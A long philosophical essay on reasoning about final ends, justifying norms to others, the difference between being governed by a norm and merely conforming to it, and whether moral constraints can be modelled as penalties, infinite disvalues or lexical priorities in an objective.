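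People sometimes give up an end rather than refine it. Garver, in a review of Richardson's *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, mentions someone who at first wants to be a doctor but finds that law school looks better the more she learns about medicine. Henry Sidgwick would have objected that she needs a common measure of the two careers to choose between them rationally. Richardson replies that Sidgwick mistakenly expected the most authoritative practical judgements to be the most general ones. A woman may be surer that she should visit a dying friend today than of any theory of what makes things good.

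### Ends that lead to other ends

Schmidtz examines how people come to have final ends. He describes "maieutic" ends (from the Greek word for midwifery), which people achieve by coming to have other ends. For example, a student who wants to settle on a career may do so by taking up medicine as something she cares about for its own sake. She chose medicine in order to settle on a career, but that is not why she goes on treating patients. Her reason for adopting an end can therefore differ from her reason for pursuing it.

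This gives her a way to compare candidates, since a profession she could never care about would not provide what she was looking for. The test is permissive, because a cruel political cause can also give someone something to live for, and would pass if that were all that mattered.

### Learning what is worth wanting

Specification and maieutic ends both begin from something a person already wants. Elijah Millgram thinks that experience can also teach people to want something new. In his dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), he attributes the dominance of instrumentalism mainly to a lack of clear alternatives, and sets out three. People can learn what two things they want are really like, and so discover that they cannot have both. They can attend to pleasure as a guide to what is desirable in itself. Love or friendship can also lead them to adjust their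 ends rationally.

Millgram later called learning of this kind "practical induction". We infer from particular cases that copper expands when heated. Similarly, he thinks, someone can infer from a few occasions that a kind of activity is worth pursuing.

An instrumentalist will say that this person wanted pleasure all along and has only learned a fact about what causes it. Millgram answers that the pleasure is not her goal but a sign that the activity is worthwhile. One can sometimes tell which it is by asking whether she would take a pill that gave her the same feeling without the activity. If she would not, she wanted more than pleasure. But pleasure is a fallible sign, since people can enjoy gambling even when it is bad for them.

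### Planning a retirement

Suppose Ruth, a geography teacher, wants a good retirement but has no clear idea of what that would be. She also wants to see her sister often, be useful to somebody, live within a modest pension and rest a bad hip. A year of travelling would be too expensive and too hard on her hip. Complete rest would suit her hip but leave her no use to anyone. She settles on teaching adults to read two mornings a week and keeping the rest of the week free, which fits everything on her list. This is specification, because she has decided what would count as a good retirement rather than found a way to bring about one she could already describe.

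On Schmidtz's account, Ruth's planning has a purpose that her list leaves out, which is to replace the things her job gave her to care about, such as her pupils and the annual field trip. The reading classes will serve this purpose only if she comes to care about them for their own sake, and not just as a way to fill two mornings.

After a term she finds the classes dull. Then a friend asks her to stand in for a missing alto at a choir rehearsal, and she practises the part all week. The same thing happens the next month. Ruth had never wanted to sing, and nothing on her list pointed to a choir, but she concludes that singing with other people is worth doing and makes it the centre of her retirement. Millgram's method has corrected the result of Richardson's. Fit with her existing ends favoured the classroom, and she needed experience to find out that she was wrong. (Richardson could accept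 this, since her new interest is now one of the ends that her plan has to fit.)

### Justification to other people

Ruth doesn't owe the neighbours a defence of choral singing. Garver suggests that Mill and Sidgwick had a practical motive for denying that people can reason about ends without a common measure, which was to protect people from having to defend their ways of life in public. But suppose the best choir is on the coast, and moving there would leave her brother to look after their father alone. He can ask her to justify the move, and telling him how well it fits her other ends is unlikely to satisfy him.

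Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher from a later generation of the Frankfurt School, thought this kind of exchange shows what Weber and Horkheimer had missed. *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) distinguishes using language to get results from using it to reach an understanding. A person who sincerely tries to reach an understanding makes three claims that the hearer can challenge: that what she says is true, that she is entitled to say or do it, and that she means it. If Ruth tells her brother that their father hardly needs any help and that she is leaving, he may dispute the fact, her right to leave or her sincerity. She has to answer each challenge with a different kind of reason. Likewise, a patient could accept a manager's claim that a schedule has the shortest average wait and still deny that the hospital is entitled to adopt it.

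Habermas holds that a moral norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it in a discussion where anyone may speak and question any claim, and nobody uses force or threats. They must also be able to accept the consequences of everyone following it. He separates the validity of moral norms from the question of what makes a particular person's life good, so he can agree with Weber that there may be no single answer about retirement. He also thinks that anyone who argues against the rules of discussion already relies on them.

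That last argument has limits, because Ruth can decline to discuss the matter. Even if she gives her brother a fair hearing, she has not agreed to treat him fairly afterwards. Real discussions also leave people out. If her father is too ill to take part, somebody has to judge what he would have accepted.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon proposes that an act is wrong if any principles that permitted it could reasonably be rejected by someone. These are principles for regulating behaviour in general, and the people considering them are looking for principles that others with the same aim could also accept. One can apply the test without an actual discussion, by stating a principle that would allow the act, working out what burdens it would place on people in different positions, and comparing these with the burdens that the alternatives would place on others. Each person's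 objection is considered separately, so small objections from many people do not add up to one large one.

In the hospital example, a principle that lets the hospital drop patients whenever this improves its average would leave the two long-stay patients untreated, and they can object to it on that ground. Treating them last would not make the other eight patients wait any longer, so those eight have no comparable objection to keeping everyone. The schedule that treats only short-stay patients is therefore not justified.

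The choice between the two remaining schedules is closer. If short stays go first, each long-stay patient waits 8 days longer than under the other schedule. If long stays go first, each short-stay patient waits 12 days longer. When all ten are equally ill, a short-stay patient has the stronger objection. If the long-stay patients are much sicker, 8 days may matter more to them than 12 days do to the others. Under this test, the choice depends on how much delay harms each person rather than on averages, and doctors can help to assess that harm.

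Some critics doubt that the number of people affected can always be ignored. Suppose treating one patient 13 days sooner meant a thousand equally ill patients each waited 12 days longer. The single patient has the larger individual objection, but most people would probably side with the thousand. Other critics suspect that "reasonably" already contains the moral answer, so that a principle's wrongness explains why people can reasonably reject it, and not the reverse. Scanlon can answer that the long-stay patients can object to the schedule without calling it wrong, by pointing out that they would never get the bed.

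### Defending morality by its usefulness

A simpler strategy would be to show that moral conduct serves everyone's ends, whatever they are. Piper (1986), in *Instrumentalism, Objectivity, and Moral Justification*, attributes versions of this strategy to philosophers from Hobbes to Rawls and argues that it faces a dilemma.

Courtesy takes little effort and makes other people more willing to help. Since nobody can know in advance whose help they will need, almost everyone has a reason to be courteous. Piper denies that this argument is a moral justification, because it applies just as strongly to a politician who is courteous in order to collect favours and use them to ruin his enemies.

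One can exclude the politician by limiting the argument to people with morally acceptable ends. Piper's second case is giving one's money away, which makes sense as a means for people who care about ending a famine but not for people who don't. The narrower the range of ends that an action serves, the fewer people the argument can address. Piper argues that if a defender addresses only people with beneficent ends, the appeal to means adds nothing to the justification. These people have a reason to give money away because doing so is beneficent, and they would have the same reason to hand out leaflets for the cause, even if that achieved less.

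The first half of the dilemma seems right. The second goes a little too far, since a donor who wants to end a famine has good reason to ask which charity feeds more people. Facts about means help decide what the donor should do, but they do not help show that ending the famine is worth doing.

*Hypothetical Justifications* (Lahno 2009) raises a related problem for Hartmut Kliemt's view that one can justify a norm to people only by appealing to aims or values they already have. On the simplest version, a norm is justified for me if following it serves my aims, which would justify cruelty for someone who enjoys it. On a better version, a norm is justified for me if my aims are best served when people in general follow it. This would explain how a rule that binds people regardless of their aims, such as keeping promises, could have a justification based on aims. But a person who benefits from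 the practice of promising may still gain by breaking a particular promise, so the argument gives him a reason to support the practice but not to keep that promise. Kliemt accepts this and relies on sanctions and people's own values to secure compliance. Lahno thinks the justification of a moral norm should also entitle others to demand that he comply.

### Where justification stops

Whatever reason Ruth gives for an end, someone can ask what justifies that reason. Lahno points out that if people could justify norms only by deriving them from other justified norms, the chain would go on forever or in a circle. The same is true of factual beliefs, so the regress is no special reason to doubt that people can justify ends. But it raises the suspicion that Ruth's reasoning must end in something she simply wants, and that the rest is a search for means to it.

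Candace Vogler's "calculative" view makes this suspicion precise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes it, almost every reason for doing something is that it is a step towards completing an action or a part of a larger whole. Chopping nuts makes sense while one is making a salad, but not once the salad is finished. Vogler does not deny that other kinds of consideration exist.

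Much of what Ruth does fits this view, since going to rehearsals is part of singing in a choir. But she also had to decide what the larger whole would be. An instrumentalist can say that she was finding the means to an end she always had, such as "a good retirement" or even "whatever would satisfy me". One can redescribe any choice this way afterwards, but Ruth couldn't have used either phrase to decide whether to sing until she had worked out what it covered. If parts and specifications count as means, her reasoning was about means, but so is much of what people call reasoning about ends.

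The charge of bare preference is harder to answer, but one reply appeals to coherence. Richardson holds that deliberation has no particular place where it must stop, and that the person deliberating ends it, rather than an ultimate principle. Garver compares this with Charles Taylor's view that a good life is good partly because it includes contemplation, but does not make contemplation good by including it, so neither is simply the foundation of the other. Lahno hopes that reflective equilibrium will justify moral norms, but admits that he has no conclusive argument that it will. In this method, associated with John Rawls, people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two agree. It also has to start from the judgements that people actually make, so a consistent bully might end up with a consistent set of cruel ends.

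Another reply is that some reasons are basic. If an act would cause someone agony, that is a reason not to do it, and on this view no further reason is necessary. Wallace and Kiesewetter call philosophers realists if they believe that there are facts about what people have reason to do, independent of anyone's deliberation. Derek Parfit, a prominent realist, imagined a man who cares about his own pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. His preferences may be consistent and he may know all the facts, yet there seems to be something wrong with them. Realists can explain that the day of the week is no reason to discount pain. They have more trouble explaining why recognising such a fact should move anyone to act. Weber would also ask what they propose to do when two people disagree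 about which reasons are basic.

In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams argues that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what they already care about. He counts loyalties, projects and emotional responses among these motivations, as well as desires. Besides finding means, deliberation can involve imagining what an option would be like, or deciding what would make for an entertaining evening, which is specification. It also corrects false beliefs, so someone who mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink it. Richardson accepts a general version of Williams's requirement, and can do so without giving up deliberation about ends.

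Williams's example is Owen Wingrave, a young man in a Henry James story whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thinks that if nothing Owen cares about could lead him to enlist by sound deliberation, the family's claim is false and they are really trying to pressure him. This seems right about Owen, but the same view is harder to accept about a man who is cruel to his wife and cares about nothing that would lead him to stop. Williams would call him brutal and selfish but would not say that he has a reason to treat her better. Scanlon thinks that he does have one and fails to see it. Korsgaard, who argued that the instrumental principle needs norms for ends, adds that Williams's requirement does not by itself show what deliberation could lead someone to do. If reason alone could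 lead any agent to morality, the cruel husband would have a reason to stop even by Williams's standard.

These replies are easier to combine if we separate two things that people may want from a justification. They may want to give the husband a reason that could change his mind, and Williams is probably right that they cannot always do so. Or they may want to know whether he could defend his conduct to his wife. He could not, because she can reasonably reject any principle that would permit it, whatever he cares about. Similarly, a hospital manager who cares only about the average wait may have no reason, in Williams's sense, to keep the two long-stay patients on the schedule. Those patients still have an objection to being dropped, and the manager cannot answer it by citing the average.

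## Being governed by a norm and merely conforming to one

A manager who keeps the two long-stay patients on the schedule only because an inspector is due conforms to the norm against dropping patients but is not governed by it, because the norm is not why the patients stay. Once inspections stop, the manager will have no reason to keep the next such patient. A lot of behaviour falls between mere conformity and being governed, since something with no idea of a norm can have a mechanism that exists because it produces conduct that fits the norm.

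### From crickets to witnesses

Mormon crickets march across the western United States in huge bands. They eat each other, so one that stops is in danger from those behind. Their marching conforms to a rule against stopping, but the rule plays no part in explaining it. *Human and nonhuman norms* places the crickets at the bottom of a scale of rule-like behaviour, because the pattern comes only from basic mechanisms for catching prey and evading predators.

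Engineers chose the thermostat's mechanism because it keeps rooms at the temperature people set, but the norm that a room should be at 20 degrees still belongs to the householder. If someone puts a lamp next to the thermostat, the lamp warms it, the boiler stays off and the room goes cold. The householder calls this a fault, but the device is responding to its reading as it always does.

Natural selection shaped the honeybee's behaviour, as the engineers shaped the thermostat's. A bee's waggle dance communicates the direction, distance and quality of food, and bees dance as they do because accurate dances helped their ancestors' colonies. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called such behaviour "pattern-governed", meaning that it shows a pattern because selection or training favoured the pattern, not because anyone intended it.

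Bees are harder to classify because they also learn. *Social signal learning of the waggle dance in honey bees* (2023) reports that bees with no chance to follow other dancers before they first danced produced more disordered dances. They got better at signalling direction with practice, but signalled distance wrongly for life. Andrews and Westra argue that norms of skill may extend to honeybees. That is possible, but improvement alone does not show that a bee treats its early dances as mistakes, because a mechanism can adjust itself without the bee recognising any standard.

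A woman who has driven in Britain for thirty years keeps left out of habit. Instructors and near misses trained her to do so, and up to a point she resembles the bee. But in France she drives on the right because she knows the rule is different there. If she drifts to the left, she regards this as her mistake, even though she was following her habit. She usually follows the norm through habit, but she can also use the norm to correct the habit. A driver who kept left in France and saw nothing wrong would have only the habit, like the bee.

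A conscientious witness is the clearest case of being governed by a norm. She says the van was green because she thinks witnesses owe the court the truth, and she would say so even if a lie would help her brother and nobody could detect it. If she remembers overnight that the van was blue, she asks to correct her evidence.

### Conceiving of a law

In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant writes that everything in nature works according to laws, but only rational beings have "the faculty of acting according to the conception of laws". This distinguishes the witness from the bee. The witness has an idea of what honesty requires, and this idea helps to explain what she says, whereas a stone falls without any idea of the law of gravity. Kant's best-known example of acting in accordance with duty but not from duty is a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same fair price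 because a reputation for honesty is good for business.

Kant adds that if reason infallibly determined what people did, they would always do what they recognised as necessary. Human beings can recognise a requirement and still fail to meet it, which is why they experience it as a command.

People can also obey a norm that they do not agree with on reflection. Allan Gibbard built a theory of normative thought around this distinction between obeying a norm and agreeing with it. Gibbard (2009), in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, recalls that his 1990 book *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* used the phrase "accepting a system of norms" for the state of mind that people express when they say what someone ought to do. He later compared this state to having a plan, which can cover situations the planner will never be in. For example, he thinks we ought to believe in natural selection given our evidence,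 but that David Hume ought not to have believed in it given his. Roughly, Gibbard is planning what to believe in each situation.

In the 1990 book, Gibbard contrasts accepting a norm with being in its grip, and uses Milgram's obedience experiments to illustrate the difference. In the best-known version, 26 of the 40 men gave increasingly strong shocks up to the last switch, marked 450 volts, though many of them sweated, trembled and protested. Gibbard thinks that such people accept that avoiding serious harm to others matters more than cooperating with an experimenter. They would say so in a frank discussion and stand by it if pressed to be consistent. But they were in the grip of norms of politeness and of doing one's part, regardless of what they would say in such a discussion.

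Some of the men may have suspected that the shocks were fake, or decided that the research justified them. Gibbard's distinction requires only that some thought they ought to stop. Unlike the crickets, those men acted as they did partly because of a social norm, but they would not have defended giving it so much weight, whereas the witness would have.

### The regress of judgements

The witness seems to judge first that a norm applies to her and then to act on that judgement. Fox (2019), in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, gives a similar account of being correctly guided by a normative theory: the agent does what the theory says because she correctly recognises that it says so. This is a good description of someone consulting a theory. If all guidance had to work this way, however, an argument would show that there is no guidance at all:

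1. A norm guides an agent only if the agent first judges that it applies and what it requires.
2. Judging is something the agent can do correctly or incorrectly, so it needs guidance from a further norm.
3. By the first premise, that norm can guide her only if she first judges that it applies.
4. This judgement needs guidance too, and so on without end, so no norm ever guides anyone.

For example, the witness has to judge whether an answer would be misleading. If she needs a rule for what counts as misleading, she also has to judge whether she is applying that rule correctly. Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" describes a similar problem with premises, in which the Tortoise keeps asking for another premise stating that the conclusion follows from the ones he has already accepted.

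One could exempt a few fundamental norms from the first premise, such as the principles Korsgaard finds in the nature of action. But if people can follow those without first judging that they apply, it is unclear why they could not follow other norms in the same way. Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, thinks that we must follow some basic rules without being able to define them, and suggests that judging something to be crimson may be an example.

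Peter Railton rejects the first premise. In *Normative Guidance* (2006), he prefers to describe guidance "from the inside out", starting with what happens in a person whom a norm is guiding. Birch (2021), in *Toolmaking and the evolution of normative cognition*, draws three ingredients of guidance from that paper and from work by Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich. The agent reliably notices or anticipates departures from the norm, feels some pressure to prevent or correct them, and knows how to do so. Railton (2021), in *Normative Guidance, Evaluative Guidance, and Skill*, adds that this pressure must come partly from the departure itself, not only from its unwelcome consequences.

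Railton's example is conversational distance. When someone stands too close, people feel uneasy and step back, often without attending to what they are doing. Someone from a culture with different norms might stay put. Noticing that the other person is too close is a trained sensitivity, like hearing a wrong note. It can be more or less accurate, but people can use it without first judging that some norm applies, so the regress does not start.

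Guidance of this kind can be quite sophisticated. *Affect Is at the Heart of Norm Psychology* illustrates Railton's later view with someone who breaks bad news gently to a colleague whom a formal letter would crush. The speaker is explicitly thinking about something else. On Railton's view, the speaker feels pressure to be gentle because of an unconscious simulation of what might happen.

This answers the regress, but the thermostat comes close to meeting the conditions, since it registers departures from the set temperature and corrects them. It clearly lacks only feeling, which seems a weak basis for such a large distinction. Railton's evidence about young children provides a better one. By the age of three or four, children often follow an adult's arbitrary but harmless rule, yet they often resist a harmful one despite the adult's disapproval. If asked why, they explain that someone would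 get hurt or that it would be unfair. Unlike a thermostat, they have some understanding of what the norm is for.

### Which rule is someone following?

Suppose a planner has never dropped a referred patient from his list. His record fits the rule "Keep every referred patient". If the list has never had more than 500 names, it also fits "Keep every referred patient unless the list is longer than 500". Nothing he has done so far shows which rule he follows.

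Saul Kripke (1982) found a more radical version of this problem in Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on rule-following. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) illustrates it with an invented operation called "quaddition", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and you answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "+" you have always meant quaddition, so you ought to answer 5. All your past sums fit both operations. You might say that you learned a general method, such as counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. She argues that even perfect knowledge of your own mind and behaviour would not include a fact that settles which operation you meant.

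Kripke's sceptic has three objections to the natural reply that you meant addition because you were disposed to give the sum. Addition is defined for all numbers, but some are too long for anyone to grasp in a lifetime, so you have no disposition to give their sum. People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and if her dispositions settled what she meant, that answer would be correct. Finally, a disposition concerns what she will answer, whereas a rule concerns what she should answer.

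Simon Blackburn answers the objection about long numbers by noting that a glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before it got there. Our dispositions might likewise extend to sums we will never reach. Paul Boghossian replies, fairly it seems, that the glass would be the same sort of object there, whereas a person would need an impossibly large brain to handle the largest numbers.

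In his own solution, Kripke gives up the search for such a fact. We say that Jones means addition when his answers agree with the community's often enough, which is useful to know if, for example, he is our grocer. Critics object that this claim about Jones is itself correct or incorrect according to some rule, and the sceptic can ask which rule. Gibbard suggests that a claim about what someone means is a claim about which sentences she ought to accept. This helps explain how a person who makes mistakes in arithmetic can still mean addition, but it does not supply a fact that a sceptic could find in the record of her past use.

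Because the puzzle applies to every rule, including the rules of chess, McPherson (2017) separates it in *Authoritatively Normative Concepts* from the question of what gives some norms real authority over what to do. So it is no special reason to doubt that moral norms can govern people. But it does mean that observers need more than a record of past conduct to tell which rule someone is following. If someone lays out two rows of 19 matches and the woman says "Oh, I forgot to carry", her remark is good evidence that she was trying to add, even if a determined sceptic could explain it away.

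### Four tests

*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* characterises the mental states behind social norms by the way they generalise, the intrinsic motivation they carry and the corrective attitudes they produce. Each of these suggests something to look for in an agent, and Gibbard's account of acceptance suggests a further test:

1. Does the agent treat departures from the norm as mistakes?
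2. Does it keep to the norm when doing so lowers its score?
3. Does it extend the norm to new cases?
4. Can it revise the norm for reasons?

One test of whether a norm governs someone is whether they react to departures from it as mistakes. Birch borrows an example from Wittgenstein, in which an architect looks at a door frame and exclaims, "Too low! Make it higher!" The architect is dissatisfied with something specific and knows what to change. But one of Milgram's volunteers who refuses to go on may then feel terrible about spoiling the experiment. He reacts to his disobedience as if it were a mistake, though he believes he was right to stop. The test therefore picks up norms that merely have someone in their grip. It can also pick up ordinary goals. A golfer may curse a missed putt, though missing it breaks no rule. Tomasello, in *Norms Require Not Just Technical Skill*, points out that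 chimpanzees have a standard in view when they strip the leaves off a stick to fish for termites.

One test of whether a norm governs an agent is whether the agent follows it even when doing so works against its other aims. *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World* treats resilience as a requirement of genuine rule-following, and the children who resist a harmful rule despite an adult's disapproval seem to have it. The hospital planner is harder to judge, because keeping all ten patients worsens his average but serves his aim if he wants a clean inspection report. Applying the test therefore requires knowing everything the agent is trying to maximise. Compulsions can also pass the test, since a man may wash his hands until they bleed while thinking that the rule he is following is absurd. Failing the test does not show that no norm is at work. Nye (2009), in *Ethics, Fitting Attitudes,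 and Practical Reason*, observes that someone can judge that she ought to get out of bed and still stay there. He thinks that such judgements exert pressure on people even when other inclinations win.

Following a norm in new cases may suggest that it governs someone, but doesn't prove it. Suppose a lawyer asks a witness whether the defendant was at the scene of a crash. He was, but he arrived afterwards. "Yes" would be true but misleading, so she adds when he arrived, although nobody ever gave her a rule about this. But a pocket calculator also gives correct answers to sums that nobody has typed before. Kripke's puzzle remains too, because any examination covers a limited number of new cases. And the examiner needs to know what the norm requires in each case. Two honest witnesses may disagree about whether to volunteer a fact that no one has asked for, and honesty could govern both.

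One possible test of whether people are governed by a norm is whether they revise it in light of its point. Suppose the planner learns that one patient no longer wants treatment, and changes his rule to "Keep every referred patient who still wants the bed". He has revised the norm in this way. But a manager might decide, a week before his bonus is calculated from the average, that long-stay patients would be "better served elsewhere". He too offers a reason, and a single revision would not show whether he is reasoning or rationalising, though one could check whether he accepts the same reason when it works against him. The test also misses people who will not reconsider a norm at all. A woman who keeps a religious fast and refuses to discuss it may be as thoroughly governed by a norm as anyone.

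The four tests work better together because they tend to fail in different cases. The man who washes his hands keeps to his rule even when it harms him but cannot revise it, and the calculator handles new sums but doesn't treat any answer as a mistake. Someone who knew about the tests and had enough to gain could still pass all four while being watched, without being governed by the norm.

### Optimising within the rules

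A tournament chess player tries to maximise her chances of winning while obeying the rules, including the rule that a player who deliberately touches a piece must move it if there is a legal move. Suppose she picks up a knight, then sees that every knight move is bad for her and that nobody is watching. She still moves the knight, to the square that gives her the best remaining chance. She has obeyed a norm that lowered her chances of winning, and maximised them among the options it left. A chess program that generates only legal moves conforms to the rules just as well, but this does not show that it would pass up a better move because a rule forbade it.

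If the player wants to win at chess, obeying the rules is part of her aim because, as Suits argued, the rules define winning. But she may also want the prize money, which she could get by quietly putting the knight back. One could describe her as maximising her chances of winning fairly. That description puts the rule into her objective, but she still moves the knight because the rule requires it.

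The rules of chess can govern a player's moves without settling what she ought to do overall. McPherson notes that she can call a move better "all things considered" and mean only that it is better by the standards of chess. If the building catches fire during her turn, it is still her move under the rules, but she ought to leave.

Railton's later work suggests an even closer connection between norms and optimising. Birch holds that skilled people have a mental model of what they are doing, which contains a standard of correct performance. Railton replies with the example of a champion mountain biker who, stung by the criticism that she rides too carefully, decides to make one run as wild as she can survive. Her model of how the bike responds to the brakes hasn't changed, but a smooth corner now feels like an error. Railton concludes that the standard comes from her goals, not from the model.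 In *Refining the Skill Hypothesis*, Birch treats this as a question that future evidence could help answer.

Railton also argues that a bare norm gives too little information to control an action, because it only distinguishes actions that fit from actions that don't. A person learning to copy a stone axe needs to know whether each blow brings the stone closer to the model. Railton thinks people follow norms by adopting them as goals or ideals and valuing progress towards them. If so, being governed by a norm may depend on the same sort of scoring that an optimiser uses.

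This account suits the axe better than the knight, since the player either moves the piece or does not. If a norm is one value among several, a large enough gain elsewhere could also outweigh it, making it a penalty rather than a constraint. Some norms do seem to work like that. A player who would put the knight back for a million pounds, but never for an ordinary prize, may still be governed by the rule in most of her games. The rule does not govern a player who follows it only when cheating would lower her expected winnings, and who puts the knight back when her opponent is out of the room and nobody is watching.

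## Whether a norm can be written into the objective

A chess player who would break the touch-move rule for a million pounds puts a high price on it. Another player might refuse any sum. Both may keep the rule for their whole careers, but a small maximisation problem shows that it matters which player a theorist copies when writing the rule into a score.

### Limits and prices

Suppose that a factory owner earns $10x - x^2$ thousand pounds a day by releasing $x$ tonnes of waste into a river. Earnings rise until $10 - 2x = 0$, so an owner who cares only about earnings will release 5 tonnes and make 25. But people downstream drink the water, and it is safe only if the factory releases no more than 3 tonnes. An owner who accepts this as a constraint has to

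$$\text{maximise } 10x - x^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \leq 3$$

Earnings are still rising at 3 tonnes, so the owner releases exactly 3 and makes 21.

The usual way to solve such problems goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. One replaces the limit with a charge, $\lambda$, on each tonne above it, and looks for the charge at which the best choice is to stop at the limit:

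$$L(x, \lambda) = 10x - x^2 - \lambda(x - 3)$$

The slope of this expression is $10 - 2x - \lambda$, which is zero at $x = 3$ when $\lambda = 4$. This value of $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, is the rate at which earnings would grow if the limit were slightly looser. With a limit of 3.1 tonnes, the owner would make 21.39, which is 0.39 more, or almost 4 times the extra 0.1 of a tonne.

A government could therefore get the same result without a limit by charging 4 for every tonne. The owner would maximise $10x - x^2 - 4x$ and again release 3 tonnes. But if the benefit doubled to $20x - 2x^2$, the owner would release 4 tonnes under the charge and still 3 under the limit.

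| Rule | Tonnes released when earnings are $10x - x^2$ | Tonnes released when earnings are $20x - 2x^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Charge of 4 per tonne | 3 | 4 |
| Charge of 8 per tonne | 1 | 3 |
| Limit of 3 tonnes | 3 | 3 |

In either version of the problem, some charge has the same effect as the limit. To find it, the government has to know how much the owner gains from each tonne, which has nothing to do with how much waste makes the water unsafe. Whether a limit or a charge is better depends on what is wrong with releasing the waste. If every tonne did the same 4,000 pounds' worth of damage, the charge would be right, and a fourth tonne would be worth releasing once earnings had doubled.

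One could also set a high charge that applies only to tonnes above the third. At 100 per excess tonne, the owner would stay at 3 tonnes until the benefit was more than 25 times the original. That may be good enough in practice, but the charge is still a price, which the owner would pay if the benefit were large enough.

The hospital's rule against dropping patients works the same way. Suppose the planner adds one day to a schedule's average wait for each patient it leaves out. The short-stays-only schedule then scores 3.5 + 2 = 5.5 days, which is worse than the 5 days for keeping everyone and treating short stays first. But if the two long-stay patients each needed the bed for twelve days instead of six, keeping everyone would raise the average to 5.6 days, and the planner would drop those two patients even though the hospital owes them no less than before.

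### Infinite penalties

An obvious fix is to make the penalty infinite. S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017) gives the example of an absolute ban on lying, which we can roughly restate as the claim that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. If everyone knows what each option will lead to, this works exactly like a constraint, because any option that includes a lie scores minus infinity and loses to any option that doesn't.

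Assigning a death a value of minus infinity stops working when outcomes are uncertain. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor who can cure a fatal disease with any of three drugs. One has a 20 per cent chance of killing the patient, another a 1 per cent chance, and the last a tiny chance. The doctor should obviously choose the last. But minus infinity multiplied by any of these probabilities is still minus infinity, so the three drugs tie, and a doctor who maximises expected utility may use any of them. Almost any action has some chance of killing someone, so driving home drunk would also tie with driving home sober.

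Infinite rewards make things worse because, as Tarsney (2019) notes in *Exceeding Expectations*, an option with some chance of an infinite gain and some chance of an infinite loss cannot be compared with any other option. If keeping a promise were infinitely good and killing someone infinitely bad, driving to meet a friend as promised would have no score, because any drive carries some chance of killing someone.

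### Lexical priority

One can avoid the ties by giving each outcome two numbers and comparing the second only when the first are equal. In Smith's version, a death is worth ⟨−1, 0⟩ and a mild headache ⟨0, −1⟩, so a death is worse than any number of headaches, although neither number is infinite. For risky options, one averages each number separately. The three drugs then score ⟨−0.2, 0⟩, ⟨−0.01, 0⟩ and very nearly ⟨0, 0⟩, so the doctor has to choose the safest.

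This ranking conflicts with continuity, one of the axioms behind expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* states it roughly as the claim that if it is wrong to choose an option, it would still be wrong if the probabilities were very slightly different. Suppose you could drive to a pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend's headache, and that it would be wrong not to go if the drive were perfectly safe. Now add a one-in-a-billion chance that the drive will kill someone. Driving scores ⟨−0.000000001, 0⟩ and staying at home scores ⟨0, −1⟩, so under this ranking you have to stay at home, even if the trip could relieve a billion headaches.

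A defender of lexical priority can reject the axiom, but then cannot write the norm into an ordinary objective, because no single numerical scale can represent this ranking when options involve risk. For every probability of killing someone, some options with exactly that probability are better than others, so each probability needs its own interval on the number line, and these intervals cannot overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the number line cannot hold a separate interval for every probability.

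In practice, the second number would also hardly ever matter. Two routes to work almost never carry exactly the same risk of hitting a pedestrian, so a driver could not take journey time into account. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, finds a similar difficulty with lexically superior goods. Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Huemer argues that if any chance of producing a masterpiece also outranks lesser goods, all charitable money should go to finding and training artists, and none to people whose lives are barely worth living.

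### A limit on risk

A more moderate rule would forbid an act only if its probability of violating the constraint is above some limit, say 5 per cent. Below that, a large enough benefit could justify the risk.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a problem for this approach in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier. You believe that you may kill a deliberate murderer but must never kill someone who endangers others unknowingly. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that each skier is unaware of the danger, and that the two chances are independent. Either shot on its own is within the limit. If you shoot both skiers, the probability that at least one was unaware is

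$$1 - 0.96^2 = 0.0784$$

or 7.84 per cent, which is over the limit. So you may shoot one skier and you may shoot the other, but you may not shoot both. Huemer thinks this violates a very plausible principle: if it is right to do one thing whether or not you do another, and right to do the other whether or not you do the first, then it is right to do both.

One reply is to judge each shot separately and never the pair. But suppose you could hit both skiers with one bullet. It would be strange if you were allowed to kill them with two bullets but not with one. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, answers that firing the single bullet still carries out two choices, much as pressing one button might both send a friend a white lie and steal a thousand dollars for charity. Tarsney admits the awkward result that you may kill the two together only if you could have killed them separately.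 If one bullet for both skiers is the only shot available, there is only one choice to make, and it is over the limit.

Others might apply the limit to the total risk from everything an agent does. Huemer objects that a court would then eventually have to stop convicting people. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent, and judges convict only when the chance that the defendant is innocent is a thousandth of that, or one in 20,000. This is far stricter than any real court, yet after 1,026 convictions the chance of having punished an innocent person would exceed 5 per cent. If each juror has a separate allowance, a juror who has convicted before may need stronger evidence than one who has not.

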